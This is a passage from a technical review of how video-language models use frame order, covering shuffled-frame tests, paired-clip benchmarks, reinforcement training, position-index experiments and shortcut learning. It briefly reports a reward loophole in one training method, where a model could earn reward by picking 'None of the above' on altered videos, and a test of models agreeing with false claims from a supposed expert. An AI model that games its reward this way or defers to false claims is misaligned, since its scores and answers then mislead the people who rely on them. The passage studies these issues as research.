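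Shuffling the frames lowers most scores only slightly. On the 51 benchmarks with both tests, models kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy when the frames were shuffled and 78% when they saw only a tenth of the video. These percentages include lucky guesses, so they can be misleading when accuracy is low. A model that falls from 30% to the 25% expected from guessing has lost everything it gained from the video, but it keeps 83% of its accuracy. The distortion is small at higher accuracies. A model that falls from 60% to 57.6% keeps 96% of its accuracy and 93% of its margin over guessing.

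Benchmarks meant to test temporal reasoning don't always require it. Song and colleagues found 15 benchmarks whose papers claim to test it, and on 6 of them models kept more than 90% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled. Seven of the 15 reached the order level, and on 6 of those, models lost at least a quarter of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled.

### Whether the benchmark or the model is at fault

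If a model scores about as well when the frames are shuffled, that is evidence that the benchmark doesn't require frame order. The model may still use frame order when it is available, and only failure on questions that need it is evidence that the model doesn't use it.

*Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark about brief events, shows that the effect of shuffling frames depends on the type of question. Qwen3.6-27B scored 28.9% with ordered frames and 29.6% with shuffled ones on questions that depend mainly on whether an event is visible. On counting questions, shuffling lowered its accuracy from 21.4% to 11.0%. A test with only the first type of question might therefore suggest that the model ignores frame order.

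Researchers are sometimes too quick to infer weak temporal modelling when shuffling a video's frames hardly changes a model's accuracy. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) made this inference from results on videos of emotions. But a model with good temporal modelling would give the same result if unordered frames are enough to recognise most of the expressions.

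### Two clips with opposite answers

One way to make a question depend on time is to ask it about two clips that share their static cues but have different correct answers. *TempCompass* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) creates such clips in three ways. It plays a clip backwards for questions about direction or gradual change, places a clip and a faster or slower copy one above the other for questions about speed, and joins two clips in both possible sequences for questions about the order of events.

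The image model SPHINX-v2 scored 89.9% on multiple-choice questions about the type of action, for which Liu and colleagues describe no paired clips. On the other four kinds of question, it scored between 36% and 45%, compared with about 30% for guessing. The paired clips therefore removed much of the static information, but some cues remain. In the event-order questions, for instance, one version of the clip shows both events at once in separate parts of the picture, which is visible in any single frame.

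TempCompass scores each question separately, so a model that gives the same answer to both clips in a pair is still right half the time. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by combining two clips and two questions in each of its 600 items. For example, a girl walking in a park speeds up in one clip and slows down in the other. The questions are whether she speeds up and whether she slows down. The model answers both questions about both clips and gets credit only if all four answers are right.

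Each answer is a choice between two options. A model that guesses independently therefore gets all four right with probability

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16 = 6.25%

A model that ignores the clips and always answers that the girl speeds up gets both questions right for one clip and both wrong for the other. Its accuracy on individual questions is 50%, but it never gets all four answers for an item right.

The table shows how GPT-5 did with different inputs, in percent.

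| Input | Single answers | Same question right for both clips | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in order | 77.3 | 58.5 | 46.3 |
| One random frame | 52.2 | 14.8 | 4.5 |
| Shuffled frames | 49.6 | 10.7 | 3.0 |
| Question only | 47.3 | 9.4 | 1.5 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| People | 99.3 | 98.8 | 98.2 |

GPT-5 answers 46.3% of the items correctly when the frames are in order and 3.0% when they are shuffled, so it does use frame order. It still fails more than half of the items, which people almost always solve. Because the items require frame order, these failures reflect a weakness in the model.

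Li, Zhao and colleagues also argue that the gap between 77.3% and 46.3% suggests that shortcuts inflate ordinary accuracy, but the shuffled and single-frame tests are much better evidence about shortcuts. The stricter score would be lower than ordinary accuracy even without shortcuts, because it requires all four answers to be right. If GPT-5 had an independent 77.3% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all four right on 0.773⁴ = 36% of the items, less than the 46.3% it actually scored.

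Some of GPT-5's failures come from the low frame rate of its input. In the main test, models received one frame per second from clips averaging 8.5 seconds, and a person can shake a cup several times between two frames. At five frames per second, GPT-5 rose to 51.0% and Gemini 3 Pro from 48.2% to 56.2%, but at ten frames per second both fell to just under 50%. GPT-5 scored lowest on how an action happens, such as its speed or force, at 32.4%, compared with 58.3% on what happens. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries of force and size of movement can be subjective.

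TimeBlind's pairs are also only nearly identical. People filmed more than half of the videos for the benchmark, and two separate recordings can differ in a pose or the angle of a cup. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ORDO*, give an exact condition for when telling two answers apart requires frame order. Let M(V) be the frames of clip V without their order, q the question and y the correct answer. Answers c and c′ require order if

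P(M(V) | q, y = c) = P(M(V) | q, y = c′)

This condition means that every unordered collection of frames is equally likely under both answers. Seeing the frames without their order therefore doesn't change the odds between the answers, so a model that ignores order can do no better than always choosing the more common one. A dataset that includes every clip both forwards and backwards, with opposite answers, meets the condition exactly, because the two versions contain the same frames.

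Luan and colleagues used this condition to design 4,000 synthetic training clips, such as moving balls that speed up or slow down. Training three open models on these clips raised average accuracy on four motion benchmarks, including TempCompass and TVBench, by 4.9 to 7.6 points. The same training with shuffled frames changed accuracy by less than a point, so the gain comes from frame order. The vision encoders stayed fixed during training, so their output must already have contained at least some of the motion information, which the language models were not fully using.

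### DyBench and training on altered videos

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, introduce DyBench, a larger set of 1,507 pairs. Each pair has one question with two, three or four options, and the model has to answer it correctly for both videos. With k options, guessing succeeds with probability 1/k², which averages 13.3% over the benchmark. There are three tasks:

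- Reversible dynamics, such as opening or closing, uses a clip and its reverse.
- Event sequence joins the same two segments in opposite orders.
- Moving direction uses a clip and its mirror image, sometimes also reversed.

Gemini-3.1-Pro got 71.7% of the pairs right with ordered frames and 7.7% with shuffled ones. GPT-5.1 fell from 44.9% to 3.0%. By contrast, the two models have similar ordinary accuracy on TempCompass, 74.5% for Gemini and 76.4% for GPT-5.1. *Before It Fades* (2026) still uses TempCompass.

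The mirrored pairs do not fully control for static cues. A car driving forwards to the left faces left, and its mirror image faces right, so a single frame can reveal the direction. However, the models did not benefit much from this cue. Moving direction was the hardest task for both models, at 36.8% for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 9.6% for GPT-5.1.

Du and colleagues also trained models to respond to such changes. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Their method, Counterfactual Relational Policy Optimization (CRPO), has four steps:

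1. A language model reads each training question and its answer, without the video, and judges whether mirroring or reversing the video would change the correct answer.
2. Software then mirrors or reverses the video.
3. The video-language model answers the question eight times for the original video and eight times for the altered one.
4. An answer to the original earns a reward if it is correct. An answer to the altered video earns a reward if it differs from the original correct answer. For questions such as the colour of an object, it must instead stay the same.

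Let c_i be 1 if answer i to the original is correct and b_j be 1 if answer j to the altered video responds as expected. Both are 0 otherwise, and c̄ and b̄ are their averages. Leaving out a reward for correct formatting, the rewards are

R_i = c_i (1 + 0.3 b̄)

R̃_j = 0.5 b_j (1 + 0.3 c̄)

Suppose six of the eight answers to the original video are correct, and four of the eight answers to the altered video change as they should. Each correct answer earns 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.15, and each changed answer earns 0.5 × (1 + 0.3 × 0.75), or about 0.61. The bonuses reward the model for both answering correctly on the original video and changing its answer when the video is altered.

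The altered videos need no labels, but this creates a loophole. During training, the options include "None of the above", which is always wrong for the original video. A model could earn the reward for the altered video by noticing that it runs backwards and picking this option, without working out what happens. Du and colleagues report that their models used the option selectively. The gains on DyBench also suggest that the models did not mainly learn this shortcut, since both videos in each DyBench pair have a definite answer.

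The table compares training methods for Qwen3-VL-8B. T-GRPO is an earlier method that adds a reward when the model does at least as well on ordered frames as on shuffled ones.

| Training | DyBench, both right | TimeBlind, all four right |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 27.8% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 52.4% | 30.5% |
| T-GRPO | 54.5% | 32.5% |
| CRPO | 58.1% | 36.0% |

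CRPO also raised accuracy on event sequence from 59.7% to 70.5%, although the training never rearranged segments. The model seems to have learned more than just recognising the alterations it trained on. But accuracy on moving direction rose only from 18.2% to 19.8%, even though the training included mirrored videos. With shuffled frames, the trained model got 13.2% of all DyBench pairs right, about the same as guessing.

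### Expectations that override the video

A model can also answer from its knowledge of how events usually unfold. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens When*, asked models to put the steps of instructional videos in order. They then rearranged the steps to make conflict videos, in which the order shown differs from the usual one, and asked again. On one dataset, GPT-4o gave the exact order for 40.8% of the original videos but 2.1% of the rearranged ones. For 80% of the videos it got right only in the original version, it gave the original order again for the rearranged version.

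However, GPT-4o could often report the order of events when no order was more plausible than another. Ahn, Choi and colleagues tested this with videos that joined four unrelated actions. GPT-4o listed all four correctly for 80.0% of these videos, close to the 85.0% that people achieved. With eight actions, it scored 51.7% and people 80.0%. Unrelated actions are probably easier to tell apart than the steps of one activity, which may account for part of the difference between GPT-4o's results on the two kinds of video.

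*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of failure. A model may never encode the relevant information, or may encode it but rely instead on an expectation, the wording or the user's opinion. The paper's benchmark, REVEAL, has five kinds of test. The table gives results in percent for four of them, though not every model was run on every test.

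| Test | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Other models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name one of six camera movements | 98 | 24.3 | 13.7–21.3 | 16.7 |
| Reject a false claim from a supposed expert | 89.6 | 78.9 | 25.5–48.1 | 50 |
| Decline to answer about a blank video | 100 | 9.3 | 14.2–56.8 | – |
| Notice anomalies in time, such as shuffled frames or cuts | 97 | 30.6 | 1.7–15.7 | – |

The fifth test splits the picture across successive frames. Each frame shows less than a fifth of the scene as vertical strips on a black background, and the next frames show other strips. Of the questions about time that people had answered correctly with the original videos, they still answered 97% correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only 11% of its correct answers. When Sethuraman and colleagues arranged the same masked frames in a two-by-two grid, every model recovered most of its lost accuracy. The models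 therefore lost accuracy mainly because they failed to combine strips from separate frames, not because the scene was cut into strips.

The test with the supposed expert is harder to interpret because its score is just the share of false claims that a model rejects, so a model that disagreed with everything would get 100%. A score below 50% shows a tendency to agree, which can hide what the model detected in the video. Adding true claims and giving credit only when a model judges both kinds correctly, as TimeBlind does with its paired questions, would separate that tendency from what the model detected.

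Sethuraman and colleagues also trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find where information is lost. A probe on the vision encoder's output identified which of four camera movements a video contained with 39.3% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Probes on the language model were 32% to 37% accurate. These results seem to show a weak signal, although the paper concludes that the encoder never makes camera movement available to a linear classifier.

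In the cases attributed to expectations, linear probes could read the signal from the encoder, but their accuracy fell to chance in the late layers of the language model. This shows that a linear probe can no longer read the signal in those layers, but not that an expectation replaced it. The probes for the encoder and the language model also used different inputs, so comparisons within the language model are more reliable than comparisons between the two.

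*Time Blindness*, by Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, reports that people recognised shapes and text more than 98% of the time in videos where only the movement of noise carries information, while the models tested scored 0%. The models may have failed partly because the input was unfamiliar, as with the noise videos of Ilic and colleagues. A model that receives only a few frames per second may also miss the movement that makes the shapes visible.

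### Scores in late 2026

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which led the original TimeBlind results, are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Du and colleagues tested two slightly newer models on TimeBlind with 32 frames per clip. Gemini-3.1-Pro got 45.5% of the items right and GPT-5.1 got 27.0%. Li, Zhao and colleagues measured 48.3% for the older GPT-5 with the same number of frames. Other settings therefore probably affect these scores, and small differences between the two papers' results are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

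Song and colleagues report results for newer models. Their Video-Index set contains 840 questions from the audited benchmarks, selected because they were especially hard for their attackers. "With tools" in the table means that a model could extract, crop and rearrange frames itself. The other models received a fixed set of up to 512 frames.

| | All questions | Without the video | Temporal questions |
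|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra, with tools | 79.3% | 18.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with tools | 71.5% | 20.7% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, with tools | 70.6% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed frames | 56.8% | 21.3% | 56.2% |
| People | 55.0% | 17.5% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 54.7% | 23.9% | 59.1% |
| Molmo2-8B, fixed frames | 19.0% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fixed frames | 9.5% | 1.4% | 11.4% |

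Three models with tools outperformed the human volunteers overall and on the temporal questions. GPT-6-Astra scored about 60 points higher with the video than without it, so the question text cannot explain its result.

How the questions were selected affects the comparison between models. Song and colleagues removed every question that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from the text or a single frame, which lowers that model's score in particular. Opus 5 checked the answers to the hardest candidate questions against the frames. This may favour Opus 5 if it approved answers that matched its own, though GPT-6-Astra still scored higher.

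The results also don't show how much GPT-6-Astra relies on frame order. Song and colleagues removed questions that Qwen3-VL-2B, a very small model, could answer from shuffled frames, but a much stronger model might answer some of the remaining ones that way. Testing GPT-6-Astra on the same questions with shuffled frames and no timestamps would help settle this.

Tools change what such a test would measure, because a system with tools may answer questions about movement well even if its network is poor at combining separate frames. GPT-6-Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 arranged frames into grids for nearly every answer, which turns order in time into position within a picture. In REVEAL, models lost accuracy when the strips came in separate frames, and a similar arrangement recovered most of that loss.

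## Models that notice frame order without reading it from the pictures

Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-8B, two open video-language models, get nearly the same results on the usual checks. They answer 74.3% and 73.7% of TempCompass questions correctly. Seeing the full video instead of one frame raises their accuracy by 23 and 20 percentage points. Shuffling the frames lowers it by 16 and 18 points, so both models must use frame order.

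These checks don't show where a model gets the frame order from. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Farrukh Rahman gave the models clips whose frames ran backwards while their position numbers still ran forwards. On questions about which way an object moves, Qwen3-VL-8B reported the reversed event in 65% of the clips. Molmo2-8B did so in 8% and reported the forward event in 67%.

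### How order enters the language model

Attention mixes tokens using weights. To set these weights, the network computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, then takes the dot product of one token's query with another's key. A larger product gives a larger weight.

Rotary position encoding adds the order by rotating these vectors. Every token has a position index, normally its place in the sequence. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) derives the method in two dimensions. The network rotates a query q at index m by the angle mθ and a key k at index n by nθ, so their dot product becomes

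(R(mθ)q)ᵀ (R(nθ)k) = qᵀ R((n − m)θ) k

where R is a rotation. The result depends only on the contents and on the difference n − m. If θ is 10° and the indices are 1 and 4, the remaining rotation is 30°. If the two tokens exchange indices, it is −30°, so the network can learn to treat "three places later" differently from "three places earlier". Real models rotate many pairs of numbers at different speeds. The fast ones separate neighbouring tokens and the slow ones separate distant tokens.

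Many models also receive the time as text. Qwen3-VL has position indices for time, height and width, and a text timestamp such as "3.0 seconds" precedes each group of frames (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Molmo2 also receives text timestamps between its frames (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, *Molmo2*, 2026).

A model can also get frame order from the token sequence itself. Most language models use causal attention, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The last frame can therefore use information from all the others, while the first cannot, whatever their indices are. Qwen3-VL works this way. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) argues for lifting this restriction for image tokens, and Molmo2 does so, even between tokens from different frames.

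### Reversed frames with forward positions

In one of Rahman's examples, the background changes from pink to blue, or from blue to pink when the clip is played backwards. The table reduces the clip to four frames.

| | Shown first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames of the backwards clip | blue | mostly blue | mostly pink | pink |
| Indices in an ordinary backwards clip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
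| Indices in the conflict clip | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The frames are the same in both versions, but in the conflict clip each frame keeps its index from the original, so the blue frame is shown first and has the last index. Qwen3-VL outputs "changing from blue to pink", which follows the order in which the frames are shown. Molmo2 outputs "changing from pink to blue", which follows the indices.

A model that gives fewer forward answers on such clips may have followed the reversed frames, or the conflict may have disrupted it. To distinguish these cases, Rahman scored every answer twice, once against the forward event and once against the reversed one. This works when reversal changes the correct answer predictably, as when "from A to B" becomes "from B to A". The control is the ordinary backwards clip, which has the same frames and differs only in the indices.

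The table gives results for two tasks from TVBench. Guessing gives 25% on direction of movement and 50% on scene changes.

| Task | Model | Backwards clip: reversed event | Conflict clip: reversed event | Conflict clip: forward event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of movement | Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9% | 65.1% | 4.7% |
| Direction of movement | Molmo2-8B | 60.3% | 7.8% | 67.2% |
| Scene change | Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.2% | 68.5% | 31.5% |
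| Scene change | Molmo2-8B | 78.3% | 14.7% | 85.3% |

Molmo2-8B can process backwards clips, since it usually reports the reversed event when the indices agree with the frames. Changing only the indices switched most of its answers to the forward event, and it was then about as accurate as on the original clips (69% on direction).

Qwen3-VL-8B scores only 38% on the original direction clips but 78.9% on the backwards ones. Rahman traces this gap to the clips, which are computer-rendered scenes of sliding objects that slow down. Objects that move up the picture tend to do most of their moving early, and Qwen3-VL-8B seems to rely on the late frames. Reversing the clip shifts that movement to the end. The backwards clips are therefore the right comparison for the conflict clips, on which Qwen3-VL-8B scores about 14 points lower.

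The evidence that Qwen3-VL follows the frames is weaker on TempCompass. On questions about gradual change, the 8B model gave the forward answer for 54.6% of the conflict clips and the reversed answer for 41.1%. Rahman attributes the forward answers to questions that can be answered from a single frame. On the 76 questions that the model had answered correctly from the video but not from one frame, it gave the reversed answer more often than the forward answer, by 24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 45). The 4B model gave the two answers equally often.

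In the conflict clips, the written timestamps still counted upwards in the order shown, so Qwen3-VL could have inferred the reversed event from either the timestamps or the frame sequence. Another of Rahman's tests separates the two by reversing the frames and moving each timestamp with its frame, so the written times count down. Rahman describes this input as consistent, but the timestamps now indicate the original order. Qwen3-VL-8B still reported the reversed direction in 80.2% of the clips, so it was not relying mainly on the timestamps. The 4B version's rate fell from 62.9% to 43.1%, so it may have used them.

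### Whether Molmo2 had another source of order

Molmo2's result follows largely from its design. Its vision encoder processes each frame separately, and its image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, so only the indices mark the order among them. If a frame moves within the sequence but keeps its index, the dot products between the image tokens stay the same. The conflict clip is therefore almost the same input as the original, and can differ only through the text between the frames, which still uses causal attention.

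Results with shuffled frames fit this explanation. Molmo2-8B scored 73.7% on TempCompass with ordered frames and 56.1% with shuffled ones, but 71.6% when each shuffled frame kept its original index. Keeping the original indices raised Qwen3-VL-8B's shuffled score only from 57.9% to 62.8%. A third version of Molmo2, based on a different language model, regained less of its score, so keeping the indices is not exactly equivalent to keeping the frames in order.

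Molmo2 had almost no way to register the order in which the frames arrived except through frame indices, so the conflict does not show that it relied on the indices over an equally accessible, more natural signal of order.

PerceptionLM is a better test of whether a model relies on the sequence or the indices. It uses causal attention and receives no written timestamps, so both cues are available and nothing else interferes. On 141 questions about gradual change, PerceptionLM-3B gave the forward answer to 71% of the conflict clips and the reversed answer to 22%, so it mostly relied on the indices.

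Researchers disagree about where video-language models get information about frame order. In *Causality Matters*, Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) introduced the reversals that Rahman later used, and concluded that this information comes mainly from causal attention. They tested Qwen2.5-VL, which received only four merged frames per clip. Reversing only the frame indices lowered the probability of the correct answer by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. Reversing the frames, with each keeping its index, lowered it by 15.5 points on multiple-choice questions.

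Shi and colleagues also blocked parts of the attention. The probability of the correct answer typically fell by less than 2 points when the question's tokens could draw on only the last frame. It fell by more than 8 points on multiple-choice questions when they could draw on only the first. This fits their account, because under causal attention only the last frame's tokens can contain information from all the other frames.

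PerceptionLM is a stronger counterexample than Molmo2, which Rahman also presents as a counterexample. Molmo2's image tokens don't use causal attention, so its results cannot refute an account of models that use it. Qwen3-VL also depends on its indices to some extent, since reversing them while keeping the frames in the correct order lowered the 8B model's TempCompass accuracy by about 6 points. Causal attention can evidently supply the order, but a model with it may still rely mainly on the indices. The model families also differ in their training, so the comparison cannot show why.

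### Where in the network the order appears

Rahman trained linear probes to predict a frame's position in the clip from the model's activations. In Qwen3-VL-4B, where chance is about 10%, probe accuracy was 16% at the input of the language model, 27% at the input to layer 3, and 84% at layer 20. The vision encoder therefore passes on little order information that a linear probe can detect, and the language model builds up most of it in its middle layers.

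With correct frames but reversed indices, the probe reached only 18% at layer 20. Rahman then copied the activations from an ordinary run into layer 3 and let the later layers continue with reversed indices. Probe accuracy fell to the same low level within about five layers, and the model's answers did not improve. The damage from wrong indices must therefore arise after layer 3.

The network must still have some information about frame order when the indices are reversed, although Rahman concludes that it never builds it. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 65.5% of the TempCompass questions correctly with reversed indices, compared with 70.3% normally and 56.8% with shuffled frames. The probe was trained on ordinary runs, so it may have missed this information because the network stores order differently when the indices change. Another result suggests that this happens. On shuffled frames that kept their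 original indices, the ordinary probe identified a frame's original place 14% of the time, while a probe trained on such clips reached 51% at its own best layer.

Activation patching gives some idea of when the models use the order. Rahman ran the models on shuffled frames and replaced the image tokens' activations with those from a run on ordered frames. Replacing them at the first layer restored all the lost accuracy in Molmo2 and PerceptionLM, but this was almost guaranteed, because it effectively puts the frames back in order before the language model processes them. In Qwen3-VL, Rahman had to replace the activations at each of the first three layers, because the vision encoder feeds extra features into each of them.

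Replacing activations only in the second half of the layers restored about 81% of the lost accuracy in Molmo2-4B, 64% in Qwen3-VL-4B and 3% in PerceptionLM-3B. In PerceptionLM-3B, the necessary information from the frames had apparently reached the question's tokens before the halfway point, while in Molmo2-4B most of it could still reach them afterwards.

### Backwards clips described as forward events

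The pictures can also show the direction of time without a frame index. For example, smoke moving back into a chimney shows that the video is reversed. Recognising this is harder than keeping track of which frame came first. A model may track the order of the frames and still describe the usual course of events instead of what the video shows.

TempCompass includes 95 clips that already run backwards, which Rahman showed to the models with normal indices. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 78.5% on the original clips to 55.6% on the reversed ones, and Molmo2-8B's fell from 78.6% to 57.1%. About three quarters of each model's errors named the forward event, twice the share expected if the model had picked wrong options at random. For example, models described a reversed construction time-lapse as a building "being constructed", although the building was coming apart.

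The two models share this tendency about equally, so it cannot explain why they differ on the conflict clips. PerceptionLM-1B's errors on backwards clips were not skewed toward the forward event, yet it gave the forward answer to 72% of the conflict clips.

Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, found the same tendency in free descriptions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described a clip as "unwrapping" whether it ran forwards or backwards, perhaps because unwrapping is the more common description. They also joined clips to their reversals, with two seconds of black in between, and asked which half ran backwards. Nearly all the open models gave the same answer to every video, so their accuracy was at chance. GPT-4o scored 52.8% on one set of clips and 54.0% on the other. The unusual question format may explain some of these failures.

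Xue and colleagues then trained models with an extra reward for describing a clip differently from its reversal. Qwen2-VL-7B improved from 50.0% to 69.1% at identifying which half of a film clip runs backwards. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved only from 50.0% to 51.4%, although it gained 10.8 points on Vinoground, a strict test of matching pairs of clips with pairs of captions. So a model can learn to distinguish two opposite events and still be unable to tell which half of a video runs backwards.

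Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, trained small classifiers on the output of vision encoders to find where information about the direction of time is lost. On videos of irreversible events, the classifiers reached 81% to 89% accuracy with V-JEPA and one version of InternVideo2, which process several frames together, but only about 50% with encoders built to process single frames. People scored 89.2%.

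DINOv2 could only score 50%, because it processes each frame separately and the classifier averages the frame tokens with weights that ignore their order. A clip and its reversal therefore give exactly the same result. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder merges neighbouring frames in pairs, as *TimeLens* (2025) notes, which gives the classifier slightly more information about order, but the classifier still reached only 50.7%.

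Even with a good encoder, a model cannot use frame order if the network connecting the encoder to the language model discards it. Han and colleagues connected InternVideo2 to a language model in several ways and trained each system to recognise clips played backwards. Accuracy stayed near chance with a connector that condensed the whole video into a fixed set of tokens, but reached 95.1% with one that kept the time steps separate. Current language models can therefore use the direction of time in the pictures if the encoder and connector preserve it and the training requires it.

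### A conflict that ordinary videos never contain

One can object that nobody will ever upload a video with mismatched position indices, because the software assigns them automatically and correctly. A singer on a baseball field is unusual but possible, whereas Molmo2's reliance on its indices causes no errors as long as the software works. Rahman partly accepts this objection and says that the conflict is a diagnostic, not an estimate of how often models fail in practice.

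Designers include the indices to give the model the order of the frames, so they are not a shortcut in the usual sense either. A model that combines them with the content of each frame can infer which way an object moved. But if a program that drops, merges or rearranges frames assigned the wrong indices, Molmo2 would probably describe the wrong sequence of events, while Qwen3-VL would be less affected.

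Indices can also cause trouble when they are in the right order. Qwen2.5-VL tied them to clock time, which gave long videos very large and widely spaced indices. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* cites the resulting difficulty with long videos as one reason for switching to written timestamps. Rahman tested the effect of spacing by making the gaps between indices eight times as large. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on questions about gradual change fell from 77.1% to 67.7%, but its accuracy on questions about speed hardly changed, so the model does not seem to judge speed from the spacing. Some of the loss on gradual change may have occurred because the larger indices were near the edge of the range the model had trained on.

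The experiments cover seven open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and two benchmarks of short videos. All the evidence on two-way attention comes from Molmo2. Larger models may rely more or less on each source of order. Outside researchers cannot run the test on closed models because it requires changing the position indices inside the model.

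## Why passing tests does not single out the intended concept

Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-8B have nearly the same TempCompass score but get the order of the frames from different sources. Differences in their design and training data could explain this, but models with identical design and training data can also differ in what they rely on.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data. The score gives no reason to prefer one of these models, so arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that training starts from, determine which one the researchers get.

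### Many models with the same score

Epidemic forecasting provides an example. In the standard model that D'Amour and colleagues use, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. If cases grow at a rate of 0.1 per day, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both fit the data. The peak share of the population infected at once is 1 − (1 + log(βD))/(βD), which is 15% for the first pair and 1.5% for the second.

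D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the 50 networks' accuracy. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
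| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

Pixelation lowered every network's accuracy, but that alone shows only that pixelated pictures are hard to classify. The spread in accuracy between networks is evidence of underspecification, because it was more than 20 times as large on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary pictures was also a poor guide to its accuracy on the altered ones.

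The choice of seed can also change how much a model relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT, with different seeds, to rate how similar two sentences are. In every version, the ratings had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then had each version rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other occupations. The difference between the two ratings had a correlation of 0.7 with the share of women in each occupation in some versions, but only 0.3 in others.

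A score on conflict videos may therefore apply only to the network that the researchers tested. Another network trained on the same clips could have the same accuracy on ordinary videos but rely more on the scene. Training several copies and reporting the spread of their conflict-video scores would show how much this reliance varies.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the shortcut improves the score. For the latter, they cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks can reflect information that is not in the picture, so the most accurate model on such data has to use them.

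Both situations seem to occur in action recognition. On HMDB51, the debiased networks did about equally well on ordinary clips but differed widely on clips with a new background, so ordinary accuracy hardly constrained how they handled the scene. On Kinetics-50, hiding everything except the person cut accuracy by more than half. The surroundings evidently carry some information that those networks could not get from the person, and training for accuracy will favour networks that use it.

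### Four levels of decision rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a network could learn into four nested levels. Its example is a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The table adds examples from action recognition.

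| Level | Stars and moons | Action recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule at all | Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Always answer "playing baseball" |
| Correct on the training data | Memorise the training pictures | Memorise the training videos |
| Also correct on similar held-out data | Use the position | Use the baseball field |
| Intended | Use the shape | Use the throwing and batting |

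The network learned to use the shapes' positions. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its filters respond the same way wherever a shape appears.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on held-out data from the training distribution but fails on out-of-distribution data. But each kind of out-of-distribution data exposes only some shortcuts. In the example of stars and moons, the moons are smaller, so a network could tell them apart by counting white pixels. Randomizing the sizes would expose that rule, but a network that uses position would still pass.

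These tests work because someone changes one cue and leaves the others alone. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) writes the difference between observing a cue and changing it in causal notation, as P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)). Suppose Y is "playing baseball" and X is a baseball field. P(Y | X) is high because people on baseball fields are usually playing baseball. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability that a person is playing baseball after an editor puts a field behind them, and the edit does not raise that probability. Testing on ordinary clips alone cannot show which of the two a model has learned.

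### Why networks may learn static cues first

Underspecification explains why a network can learn a shortcut, but not why this happens so often. One proposed reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit simple functions before complex ones. A network can detect grass in any single frame, but it must compare several frames to detect a swing.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. Suppose someone wants to send the labels of n clips in as few bits as possible, to a receiver who already has the clips. The sender can first describe a rule and then list the corrections it needs. The total length is

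L(rule) + n × (bits of correction per clip)

Here are three rules with invented costs:

| Rule | Bits to describe the rule | Bits of correction per clip |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Movement | 21,000 | 0.10 |
| Movement plus thousands of incidental details of the places | 121,000 | 0.05 |

The scene rule gives the shortest message for up to 50,000 clips, because the movement rule takes 20,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.4 bits per clip. The movement rule gives the shortest message from there to two million clips, and the third rule does beyond that. Marty and colleagues argue that real networks have both thresholds, so more data can rule out a trivial shortcut, and less data can keep a network from learning complicated cues that will not hold elsewhere. On a partly synthetic benchmark, they found that the features networks used changed with the amount of data in the same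 way as the features that gave the best compression.

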